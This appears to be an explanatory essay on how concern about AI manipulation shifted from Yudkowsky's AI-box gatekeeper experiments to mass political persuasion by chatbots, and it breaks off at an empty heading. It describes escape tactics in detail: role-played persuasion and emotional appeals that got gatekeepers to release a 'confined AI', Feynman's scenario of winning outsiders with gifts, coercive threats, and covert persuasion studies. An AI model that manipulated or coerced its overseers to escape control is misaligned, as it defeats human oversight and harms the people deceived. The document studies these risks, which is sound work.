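# How the worry about AI manipulation moved from one gatekeeper to mass persuasion

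## What are the two worries, and what changed between them?

AI manipulation occurs when an artificial intelligence system changes what people believe or do by getting around their judgement. Concern about it has taken two main forms. In the 1990s and 2000s, writers mostly feared that a machine far cleverer than any human would talk its way out of confinement. Since about 2018, most research, company policy and law on the subject has focused on how far AI systems can shift the opinions of millions of ordinary users and voters.

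The older worry is that an AI could persuade one person to release it. Suppose that researchers build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. As a precaution, they seal it in hardware whose only link to the outside is a text terminal. The person at the terminal, the gatekeeper, is the only one who can decide whether to release the AI, knows that it may be dangerous, and has resolved to refuse. The AI types for a few hours, and the gatekeeper lets it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described this situation in 2002 and made what we can call the gatekeeper claim, that such an AI could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". His imagined sceptic gives the obvious reply that a person can always just say no.

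The newer worry is about AI that talks to many people. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was using AI chatbots to text voters in autumn 2026 despite being "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns load such chatbots with approved material. The chatbots can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Voters also go to chatbots themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

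These chatbots run on language models, computer programs that have learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. This lets them answer questions, summarise documents and argue a case. Whoever operates the chatbot can steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see.

### Five differences

The outcome at the terminal depends on one person, who is hard to persuade. Yudkowsky stipulated that the gatekeeper makes the decision alone and knows the AI project well. Most voters have not prepared themselves to resist persuasion as the gatekeeper has, but a single voter decides almost nothing, so a persuader has to reach a great many of them.

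The two scenes also differ in who wants the persuasion. The confined AI has its own goal, which it could pursue better outside, while the campaign chatbot has whatever goal a client wrote into its instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe a widely shared fear that the companies behind chatbots could alter them to steer what millions of users believe. Their example is Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Persuasion can also happen without anyone intending it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite studies of products that developers had optimised to keep people engaged, some of which fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

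The two worries probably differ most in how capable the AI must be. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Vinge argued that, over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door. The newer worry applies even to AI without such an advantage. Bengio and colleagues found that, in experiments, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as people who aren't experts in persuasion. An AI no better than an average campaign volunteer could still matter if it can talk to thousands of people at once.

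Persuading a gatekeeper at a terminal is a single event that nobody can reverse, whereas persuasion of a public is measured statistically. Researchers compare people who met a persuasive chatbot with people who did not, and the difference in average outcomes is called the average treatment effect. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue covertly for eight weeks against participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They estimated a shift of about one percentage point on a hypothetical ballot, with a margin of error that included zero. A real shift of that size could decide a close election, but researchers could infer very little from it about a gatekeeper, because the same small average can come from a hundred people who each move slightly or from one who changes their mind completely.

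The two worries also differ in how the harm happens. If an AI persuaded its gatekeeper, almost all the harm would come from what a superintelligence did once it was free, and it could come quickly. With a mass public, the harm is the sum of many small changes in how people vote, spend and look after their health. Bengio and colleagues add that manipulative content could more slowly weaken public trust in sources of information generally.

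The two worries can overlap, because an AI slipping out of human control might manipulate the people who oversee it. The speaker in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls influence over a human a "weak link" in several other risks, including loss of control.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Writers on both worries use these four words loosely. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives definitions that fit together. Persuasion, the widest term, covers any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. It includes rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and sound reasons, and leaves the listener free to weigh them. It also includes manipulation, in which the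 persuader deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

Under this scheme, coercion is not manipulation, because it forcibly restricts a person's choices. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents sway one another, defines coercion more fully as changing the target's incentives by threatening and imposing penalties for non-compliance. If a confined AI threatened to publish the gatekeeper's private messages unless it was let out, that would be coercion even if everything it said were true.

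Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the difference between rational persuasion and manipulation by contrasting an AI model that gives someone the facts for a well-informed healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful decision.

Bengio and colleagues instead define manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without that person's full awareness or understanding. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ when an advertisement plays on fear so heavily that every viewer recognises the tactic. The advertisement may still weaken viewers' reasoning, which would make it manipulative by Google DeepMind's definition, but arguably not by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because the viewers understand how it is trying to influence them.

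Researchers cannot tell from a changed opinion alone how the change came about. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because fair arguments may have produced some of the change. They separately count eight manipulative tactics in the model's replies, including appeals to fear, false promises and a false sense of urgency.

The gatekeeper claim never depended on the distinction between manipulation and honest persuasion. If the AI gets out, it makes no difference whether it used a lie or an excellent argument, and Yudkowsky allowed the player in the AI's role to ignore the usual ethics of persuasion. Companies and lawmakers have to make the distinction because they want to restrain manipulation without restricting teachers, doctors and honest campaigners. Bengio and colleagues expect that limits on manipulation will probably also restrict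 some useful applications of AI.

### Tests and company rules

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, and the model's developer usually runs it before release. The Google DeepMind study is a large example, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first marked their view on a question of public policy, investment or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question for at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden instruction to favour one side, while a comparison group read one-sided information cards. Everyone then marked their view again and had chances to act on it, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a cash bonus.

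The investment funds, food supplements and campaign groups in the study were all fictitious. Akbulut and colleagues explain that researchers cannot justify causing real harm to participants, so the team measured low-level effects as a sign of larger ones. The same ethical limit would presumably apply to any test that asked participants to make a real, irreversible decision.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Google DeepMind calls this threshold a critical capability level. At least 12 companies had frameworks by late 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

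Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places manipulation under misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model. It covers misalignment, in which a model's own behaviour departs from what humans intend, separately. The company also argues against costly security measures for manipulative models, because the harm would arrive at a "lower velocity" and society could defend itself. Both reasons would be weak if the concern were a superintelligence escaping confinement.

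### How the emphasis moved, and why it may have

In 1993 Vinge argued, against the engineer Eric Drexler, that nobody could safely confine a superhuman mind. In 2002 Yudkowsky began the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays the confined AI and another the gatekeeper. From about 2018 the concern widened to the public, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the public a capable chatbot. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Google DeepMind's first safety framework dates from May 2024. AGORA's summary of it, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, lists autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research among the framework's subjects, but not manipulation. Google DeepMind added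 a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. By November 2026 Velez and colleagues had finished a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot in ordinary life.

Several explanations for this change are plausible, and more than one may be right. The one that reflects best on researchers is that they chose the question they could test. Nobody can yet test a superintelligence on a gatekeeper, but anyone with access to a current model can test whether it changes people's minds. If this explains the shift, researchers should say they chose mass persuasion over gatekeepers for that reason, and interest in gatekeepers should revive as models improve. The explanation would be weaker if researchers passed up a feasible test, such as having a current model try to persuade one well-informed person who is determined to refuse. There is already some reason for doubt, because Google DeepMind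 looks for parts of a danger that it cannot test as a whole. It has a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, skills that a model would need to undermine human control.

Ease of measurement is the narrower idea that, among the questions they could test, researchers chose the cheap ones. An attitude-shift survey experiment needs paid participants, a message or short chat, and a rating scale, while the field experiment by Velez and colleagues needed a purpose-built chatbot platform and twelve weeks of participants' time. If cost matters, studies should cluster around the survey design even where researchers think other evidence would be more informative. There are signs of this. Velez and colleagues write that nearly all the evidence comes from survey experiments, and in a sample of seven experiments that Bengio and colleagues present as representative, the longest session with a stated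 length lasted 30 minutes. But if people feared mass persuasion before anyone ran such experiments, convenient measurement did not start the worry, though it may have kept it going.

Politics might explain why the worry shifted from the gatekeeper to voters. If so, attention should rise around elections and scandals, and lawmakers and funders should be asking for the research. Interest that held steady between elections would weaken this explanation, as would a large body of research on persuasion with no political stake. The evidence on the second point is mixed. Velez and colleagues begin from the fear that chatbots could undermine democracy, but Akbulut and colleagues gave investments and food supplements the same weight as public policy.

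The remaining explanation is that the public release of chatbots drew in new researchers. According to Bengio and colleagues, ChatGPT grew from 200 million weekly users to 700 million in about a year, which gave scholars of public opinion something to study. If this explanation is right, the newer papers should be by people who never wrote about confined superintelligences, and the number of papers should jump after 2022. Velez and Kalla, professors at Columbia and Yale, fit the pattern. But Velez and colleagues had a grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, so the newcomers are not wholly separate from the older community. The explanation would be much weaker if writers who once worried about gatekeepers had turned to mass persuasion before the public had chatbots. ChatGPT also cannot explain why the concern widened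 around 2018, because it was not released until 2022.

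## How did the fear of one persuaded gatekeeper arise?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quoted the passage in 1993, but argued that such a machine would use its advice to escape confinement.

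Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, who, by Vinge's account, agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming soon and would threaten humanity's position, but thought built-in rules or physical confinement would let people use their results safely. Vinge thought neither would work. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. Physical confinement would fail because the machine would think so much faster than the people confining it. In his thought experiment, the prisoner does ten years of thinking in a little over five minutes of its masters' time.

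This prisoner differs from a human only in speed, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity." He thought a mind of a different kind was a better guide to the future, since a dog's mind running at very high speed would still be a dog's mind. If even the weak version could get out, the strong one presumably could too.

In Vinge's story, though, the prisoner goes free because the masters take advice that happens to release it, not because anyone changes their mind about it. Another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), leaves out the advice and has the prisoner come up with "a way to escape". The gatekeeper claim, in which the guard ends up wanting to open the door, came nine years later, from an argument on a mailing list.

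### The dispute and the rules

In July 2002 Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, posted *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which announced that he had played the AI in two games. Michael Wiik, a subscriber to the list, called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it could prove. Yudkowsky replied that people kept proposing to confine an AI until it had persuaded them that it was "Friendly", meaning, roughly, that its goals were good for humans. When he objected that the AI could take control of the minds around it, whatever the physical and digital security, they said they couldn't imagine anything it could say to convince them if they didn't want to be convinced. He devised the game to show that they were wrong.

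The people he was arguing with needed a gatekeeper who would hear the AI's case and let it out if the case was good. But a dangerous AI would have every reason to make the same case as a safe one. A gatekeeper who never listened would be secure, but the plan would be pointless because even a safe AI would stay locked up.

The first two games had only two rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. After the second, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol. The players publicly announce the game and how much the AI player will pay if the gatekeeper refuses to free the AI. Then they meet in a private chat channel. The gatekeeper must stay and talk for an agreed time, which Yudkowsky suggests should be at least two hours. The gatekeeper may not turn away from the screen to listen to classical music, or threaten to destroy the AI's hardware the moment it argues for its freedom. When the time is up, the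 gatekeeper can leave, but the game continues for as long as the AI player can keep the gatekeeper talking. At the end, one of them publicly announces who won.

The AI player controls most of the fiction. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here it is", and within the game the cure works. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what the gatekeeper finds. The gatekeeper doesn't have to care about any of this, and may resist with logic, with bad logic, by flatly refusing, or by dropping out of character.

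Yudkowsky banned real bribes and threats. The AI can promise the fictional gatekeeper anything, but the person playing the AI can't offer the other player $100 after the game or threaten them with real violence. The only money at stake is the sum agreed in advance. Without this ban, a release might show only that the gatekeeper player had been offered more than that sum, when the dispute was about what words could do.

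He also required the gatekeeper to let the AI out knowingly. Tricking someone into typing "You are out" does not count, and neither does getting them to accept the blueprint of a device that a real AI could obviously use to escape. In this respect the game is harder for the AI than reality would be. Vinge's prisoner would lose under this rule because its masters follow its advice without meaning to free it.

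The gatekeeper decides alone and has both the authority and the physical ability to release the AI. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI behind lax security might get out by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but that was a different question. Gatekeepers can't consult their friends during the game or insist that the AI address an imaginary committee. The sceptics had said that nothing could persuade them personally once they had made up their minds, so the test has one such person play the gatekeeper.

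Using one gatekeeper was a choice about what to test, and people need not guard a real AI that way. The same 2002 page proposes games with committees. In one, the AI has to convince every gatekeeper, or a majority. In another, each member can physically free the AI but is permitted to do so only when all act together. The AI can talk to any member in secret, and that member can tell the others the truth about the conversation or lie. Yudkowsky expected these variants to take much longer and left them for other people to run.

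The last rule is that neither player may ever reveal what happened, apart from the outcome, unless both agree. When a subscriber asked to see the first two conversations, Yudkowsky refused, because readers would say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He thought people who didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added, perhaps half joking, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives complete control of a computer.

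### Yudkowsky's five games

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and let the AI out. David McFadzean played in July for $20. He knew about Russell's game and said it proved nothing, but he still let the AI out. Yudkowsky told the list that McFadzean's game took about four hours, roughly two hours longer than the rules required him to stay.

Yudkowsky (2008) briefly described three later games in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had begun making him offers such as "I'll pay you $5000 if you can convince me", and he played three of them after checking that they could afford to lose the money. The first let him out, and the next two refused. He then stopped playing. "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose," he wrote.

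Russell and McFadzean each gave up a small prize by releasing the AI. The three later gatekeepers, if they played on the terms that Yudkowsky quotes, risked a large sum of their own money, which put them a little closer to the position of a real gatekeeper, who has something to lose. The two groups also differed in what they believed. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated confining AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, but the later three seemed to him merely curious. With two games of one kind and three of the other, nobody can tell whether either difference mattered.

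### Games played by others

Other people took up the game, mostly on LessWrong, the online forum that grew around Yudkowsky's writing. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI in 2013. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost, described going through a phase of wanting to let the AI out and later disowned the decision after "a fair bit of thought", which would be too late for a real gatekeeper.

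Tuxedage did not think these wins were typical. He wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and that he knew of hardly any AI players who had won, out of a great many games. He attributed his own win to a prepared script and "emotional trickery". He also banned gatekeepers from answering every message with "k" and from browsing other websites during the game, both of which he read Yudkowsky's protocol as allowing.

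*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes the most informative game, which its players agreed to publish. pinkgothic, an experienced player of text role-playing games, played the AI, expected to lose, and sat in a padded closet to get into the part. The gatekeeper, a regular role-playing partner, put the chance of an AI win at zero and planned to wait until time ran out. They used Tuxedage's rules and a limit of two and a half hours.

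For most of that time the gatekeeper asked questions, and pinkgothic struggled to introduce a prepared argument. Playing the AI, pinkgothic eventually argued that keeping a thinking being in something like sensory deprivation was cruel and would gradually wear down its ability to think. The gatekeeper could undo the damage by restoring the AI from a backup whenever it broke down. But then the AI had no way of knowing whether this had already happened, perhaps many times, and it begged the gatekeeper to say that this was the first time. The gatekeeper would not reassure it, asked a few more questions, and then let it out.

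By pinkgothic's own account, the gatekeeper released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes. Pinkgothic had said before the game that the AI would lose if it was still confined after two and a half hours, but the gatekeeper hadn't looked at the clock. The AI had therefore already lost on the agreed terms, although Yudkowsky's protocol would have let the game continue. A third person who reviewed the session accepted it as a win but had one reservation. The players had agreed beforehand that competent people had built the AI, which may have made the gatekeeper more trusting. Even so, the gatekeeper does seem to have changed his mind. Before the game he put the chance that a confined AI would win against him in a similar scenario at 25%, and afterwards at 90%.

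The argument required a gatekeeper who could feel sorry for the AI, but it didn't require superhuman intelligence. pinkgothic thought it would work on many people but not on everyone. Friendship may also have helped. Tuxedage had advised against playing with friends, because the AI player knows which arguments to use on them and they sympathise more readily. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is the losing gatekeeper's account of a later game, in which the two players lived together, put up no money and did not announce the game on LessWrong beforehand. Gatekeepers have also continued to win. In *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, an AI player describes devising a new strategy and losing.

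### What a failure of imagination proves

Yudkowsky's main argument does not depend on any of these results. As he put it, failing to think of a convincing argument just means that your brain has run a search and not found one yet. A sceptic who concludes that no such argument exists is assuming that they could think of everything anyone might say. People regularly change their minds for reasons they couldn't have listed the day before, and a superintelligence could search much further than they can.

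If an ordinary person wins as the AI, the sceptic's position weakens, because the gatekeeper's prediction has failed even against a human. A human's defeat does much less damage to the gatekeeper claim, since a superintelligence might have succeeded where the human didn't. This asymmetry is reasonable, but it means that very little a human player does could count heavily against the claim. Yudkowsky did allow for a negative answer to the narrower question. He wrote that role-playing should give both sides a fair chance of winning, whereas it would have been a fair answer if the experiment had shown that the AI's side had no chance.

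The argument works well against overconfidence, because it shows that a gatekeeper can't rule out the existence of a convincing case for letting the AI out. But it doesn't show that there is one for every gatekeeper, or that an AI could find it in a few hours of typing. Nobody can list everything that might be said in favour of eating gravel, yet most people reasonably expect to refuse. To show that the AI would succeed, Yudkowsky needs evidence about how persuadable determined people are, and he offered the games as that evidence.

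### Objections to the games

The most common objection is that the gatekeeper can just say no. Yudkowsky quotes a poster on another forum who could have typed "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. His protocol forbids ignoring the AI, but it allows a gatekeeper to read every message and answer "No". Yudkowsky replies, in the dialogue that opens his page, that the AI "would make you want to let it out", so the gatekeeper could still refuse but would no longer wish to. The two sides disagree about whether words can do that to a determined person in one evening, and two of the five gatekeepers held out. Tuxedage's ban on one-letter replies removed an easy defence. pinkgothic won under those rules, so that win is weaker evidence about a gatekeeper who is free to stonewall.

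Secrecy is a more serious problem. In *The AI Box Experiment*, Byzantine Laser started a discussion of the first two games on a forum for a science-fiction role-playing game. A poster called gambler1650, who claimed to be a scientist, doubted that the games had happened at all. The two players might have agreed to pretend, or might have been one person with two accounts. Another poster, Arenamontanus, knew some of the people involved and thought them sincere, but wanted someone to run the experiment properly, without secrecy, and publish the result. pinkgothic reports a subtler suspicion, that the gatekeepers agreed to announce a release because it would draw attention to the dangers of AI. The rules exclude real-world considerations of that kind. Yudkowsky wrote that he had neither bribed anyone nor broken the spirit of the experiment ("I just did it the hard way"), but readers can't check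 this without a transcript.

Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy, that readers would say they would never have done what the gatekeeper did, was at least half right. When pinkgothic published the conversation, one of the first commenters said almost exactly that. But the same commenter found the account very convincing about what would happen with a real confined AI, because sooner or later somebody would let it out. Another commenter pointed out that publishing the log had done more to make escape seem plausible than keeping it secret would have. When pinkgothic wrote to Yudkowsky, he turned out not to oppose the publication.

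The gatekeepers were also volunteers with little to protect. Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, was impressed by the games but asked how committed the gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he wondered what they thought would go wrong if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He suggested holding a public conversation with each gatekeeper before the game, where other people could offer reasons to refuse, so that a later change of mind would mean more. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it the next time he set up a game.

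A human playing the AI is a far weaker persuader than a superintelligence would be, which makes each win more striking. But the gatekeeper knows that the AI is played by a human and that releasing it will harm nobody, so the gatekeeper loses little by giving in. A real gatekeeper would have far stronger reasons to refuse, and the games can't show whether those reasons would outweigh a superintelligence's greater skill at persuasion.

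Colin Hales doubted that a confined AI would understand people well enough to persuade them. In *RE: AI-Box Experiments*, Hales (2002) thought that an AI could learn to understand the world only by living in it, as a pianist learns by playing the piano. An AI that knew its jailer well enough to argue its way out would therefore never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but replied that people would still propose a bigger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or would train the AI on the outside world before confining it. The second possibility now looks like the realistic one, because language models learn from human writing before anyone decides how to confine them. This makes Hales's objection much weaker.

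Another weakness of the set-up is that it relies on a single gatekeeper, unlike a real prison. Arenamontanus wrote in the forum discussion that plenty of prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way because they face a system of checks and penalties. Others in the thread proposed giving control of the AI's outside connections to people who never talk to it, much as prison psychologists don't carry the keys to the cells. (One also worried about outsiders who might campaign for the AI's freedom.) These are good reasons to doubt that persuading one person would be enough in a well-run laboratory. Yudkowsky's proposed committee games would have tested some of this. But Arenamontanus also pointed out that an AI doesn't need anyone to release it if it can get somebody to run a program on a connected computer or follow advice that looks harmless.

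Yudkowsky sometimes called the AI box an experiment, but he wrote that the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that was better than no evidence. His assessment seems about right. The games show that some people who are sure they would refuse can be mistaken, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens or what a careful institution could prevent.

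### From the box to the oracle

Philosophers took up the problem a few years later, and they were more interested in designing the box than in playing the game. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk by David Chalmers, lists the precautions he proposed: creating AI inside a simulated world, letting in no outside information, avoiding "red pills" (a reference to the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill reveals to the hero that his world is a simulation), and going slowly. Human observers could watch the simulated minds, but the minds must not be able to see the observers' reactions, or they could use those reactions to manipulate the observers into releasing them.

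Chalmers thus relied on keeping the AI ignorant, whereas the AI-box experiment had relied on the gatekeeper's resolve. His approach turned Hales's objection into a safety measure, since an AI that has learned nothing about humans has little knowledge to use in persuading one. Chalmers was less hopeful in *The Singularity*, the 2010 paper that followed the talk. He argued that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because people have to observe an AI to get anything out of it, and observing it lets information out. He also argued that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world would almost certainly manage to.

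*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, studied a more useful kind of confinement, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. It examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that one might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Vinge's earlier argument suggests why. People build an oracle for its advice, so they lose the benefit if they refuse to take any. Every answer is also a chance to influence the person who asked, even if the oracle never mentions its own release.

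Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to many more readers. Bostrom divided confinement into physical containment, which keeps the AI from acting on the world directly, and informational containment, which restricts what can pass in and out. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that the human at the terminal was a weak point in both. He called the AI's skill at persuading people "social manipulation" and listed it among six "superpowers" that a superintelligence might have, with others such as hacking and strategic planning. Bostrom wrote that an AI with this power could talk its gatekeepers into letting it out, and could also recruit human supporters and persuade states and organisations to do what it wanted.

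## When did the concern widen from one listener to the public?

The idea that a confined AI might win over outsiders as well as its gatekeeper predates Bostrom. In June 2001, nine months before Yudkowsky's first game, subscribers to the SL4 mailing list were discussing how to jail an AI whose intentions they couldn't be sure of. One imagined visiting it for half an hour with no key to the box and a gun to use on its processor. Carl Feynman, an engineer active in futurist circles since about 1992, replied that it is easy to keep an AI in a box if nobody ever means to let it out. A useful jail has to allow for release, and Feynman told a story about how the AI might get out while everyone was still suspicious of it.

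In Feynman's scenario, five people visit the AI in turn. One gets stock tips that make him a billionaire, and another gets advice that saves her marriage. A mathematician gets a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a guru gets spiritual insights that start a mass movement, and a pharmacologist gets the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI is nice to all of them and never asks to leave. Then the billionaire offers five billion dollars to have it run a fund, the pharmacologist wants it to have a brain scanner and a laboratory, and the guru's followers promise to hold a vigil on the lawn until they can consult it. The gatekeeper might refuse to release it, but Feynman doubted that the board of directors, the government and a system administrator with a stolen backup tape would all hold out.

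Feynman thought that a superintelligence could perhaps control people's minds more directly, but he left this out because some readers disagreed and the story worked without it. The story also avoids the objection that a gatekeeper can just say no, because the crowd would still be there after a refusal. But it may not describe manipulation. If the cures work, the people on the lawn have good reasons to want more of them, and the AI has misled them only if it is hiding what it would do once free.

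So the two worries were never fully separate. But public opinion matters in Feynman's story only because it can get the AI released. Once the AI was out, it would make no difference if everyone changed their minds back. The message doesn't seem to have started a line of research. A LessWrong user who brought it up many years later remembered little more than that people had begged for the AI's release, and someone else had to find the text.

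### People become the manipulators

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report with 26 authors, treated the public as a target in its own right. It considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI to undermine someone else's security, with technology that already existed or plausibly would within five years. It contrasted this with AI safety research, which deals with unintended harm. It also left AI that outperforms humans at everything largely outside its scope. The group knew what it was leaving out, since Miles Brundage worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed and his co-author Roman Yampolskiy had already published on how to confine a superintelligence.

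Brundage and colleagues mainly argued that AI could reduce the labor needed to tailor deception to each person. In ordinary phishing, a fraudster sends the same trustworthy-looking message to a huge number of people and fools very few of them. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one victim's friends, job and interests, works better but takes a lot of skilled research for each victim. An AI that did the research and the writing would let the fraudster tailor messages to everyone. They applied the same reasoning to politics, where a campaign could send individually tailored disinformation to voters in swing districts. They were most concerned about authoritarian states, which could also use AI to watch their citizens.

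The evidence in 2018 consisted mostly of demonstrations and analogies. Security researchers had built a system that wrote tailored tweets and got many people to click on its links. Facebook had altered the news feeds of over half a million users and slightly changed the emotional tone of what they posted. Automated accounts had joined arguments about the Syrian civil war and the 2016 American election, but Brundage and colleagues said it was unclear how much these accounts had changed anyone's opinion. Clicks are weak evidence about votes, since people click on many things they don't believe.

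The concern applied to an actual system a year later, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts, so it published only a much smaller version. Brundage, who had by then joined OpenAI, helped write the announcement, as did Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had also co-written the 2018 report.

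OpenAI then released larger versions in stages so that it could look for misuse of each before publishing the next. The first version, released in February 2019, had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) said that malicious use of the August model could still change the plan to release the largest. The plan didn't change, and OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months after the first.

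In a sense OpenAI had put GPT-2 in a box, but it did so to keep people from reaching the model. Nobody thought GPT-2 would try to get out. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit it produced reasonable text only about half the time.

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) divided the people likely to misuse GPT-2 into amateurs, moderately skilled programmers, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. OpenAI monitored forums where people had organised disinformation before and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who didn't understand the technology well, but no significant attempt to do it. Many academics who study language processing had expected as much. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019)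 reported that most of them reacted negatively to OpenAI's original release decision, and that some complained that the model was nothing special and OpenAI only wanted publicity.

The quiet nine months give the sceptics only limited support. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring public forums could not reveal what state-sponsored groups were doing, and those groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model. The researchers also knew that several governments had experimented with it.

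Their best evidence about readers came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and asked people whether the result was credible. About 66% found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible. The two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real newspaper. But the researchers had picked the most readable three or four of every 20 stories, so the scores partly reflect human selection. They then ran a second study without hand-picking, in which many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away. Neither study shows that the stories changed anyone's political opinions, because a reader can find a story credible and keep the same opinion.

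The next study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), did measure opinions. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor, and tested it on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* reported that GPT-3 needed little help to write many short messages on one theme, such as denying climate change. It could also rewrite news articles to suit a chosen view and imitate the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. CSET had in mind manipulation by governments, especially those of Russia and China, using the model as part of what it called a human-machine team. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted CSET's judgement that no existing system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a disinformation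 campaign during the 2016 election.

For the persuasion task, people read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected. The share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled. But a share can double from a low starting point without most people changing their minds, and many people probably have no settled view on sanctions on China. The human selection also makes it hard to say how much of the effect was due to GPT-3. CSET nevertheless considered its results a low estimate, because a government with more money and fewer scruples could do more. It described a future of automated disinformation as plausible but not inevitable.

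CSET then worked with OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory on a broader study of influence operations, which are organised and usually covert campaigns to sway public opinion. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) drew on existing research and an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts. The manipulators were again human propagandists. Language models would make propaganda cheaper, so more people would attempt it, and firms that produced it for hire could gain an advantage. Investigators often discover campaigns by finding the same text in different places, and a model that writes every message afresh would remove that clue. Propagandists might also adopt new tactics, such as chatbots that talk to targets one at a time.

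Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but they called their task "inherently speculative" and did not claim to know exactly how propagandists would use them. They listed four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute its output, and an audience that comes to believe it. Yudkowsky's AI already has its audience, so only the last of these is in doubt. Because a propagandist needs all four, companies and governments have more places to intervene. CSET had already recommended concentrating on distribution, for instance by removing fake accounts, because GPT-3's writing was so hard to tell from a person's.

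### Lasting harm without a confined superintelligence

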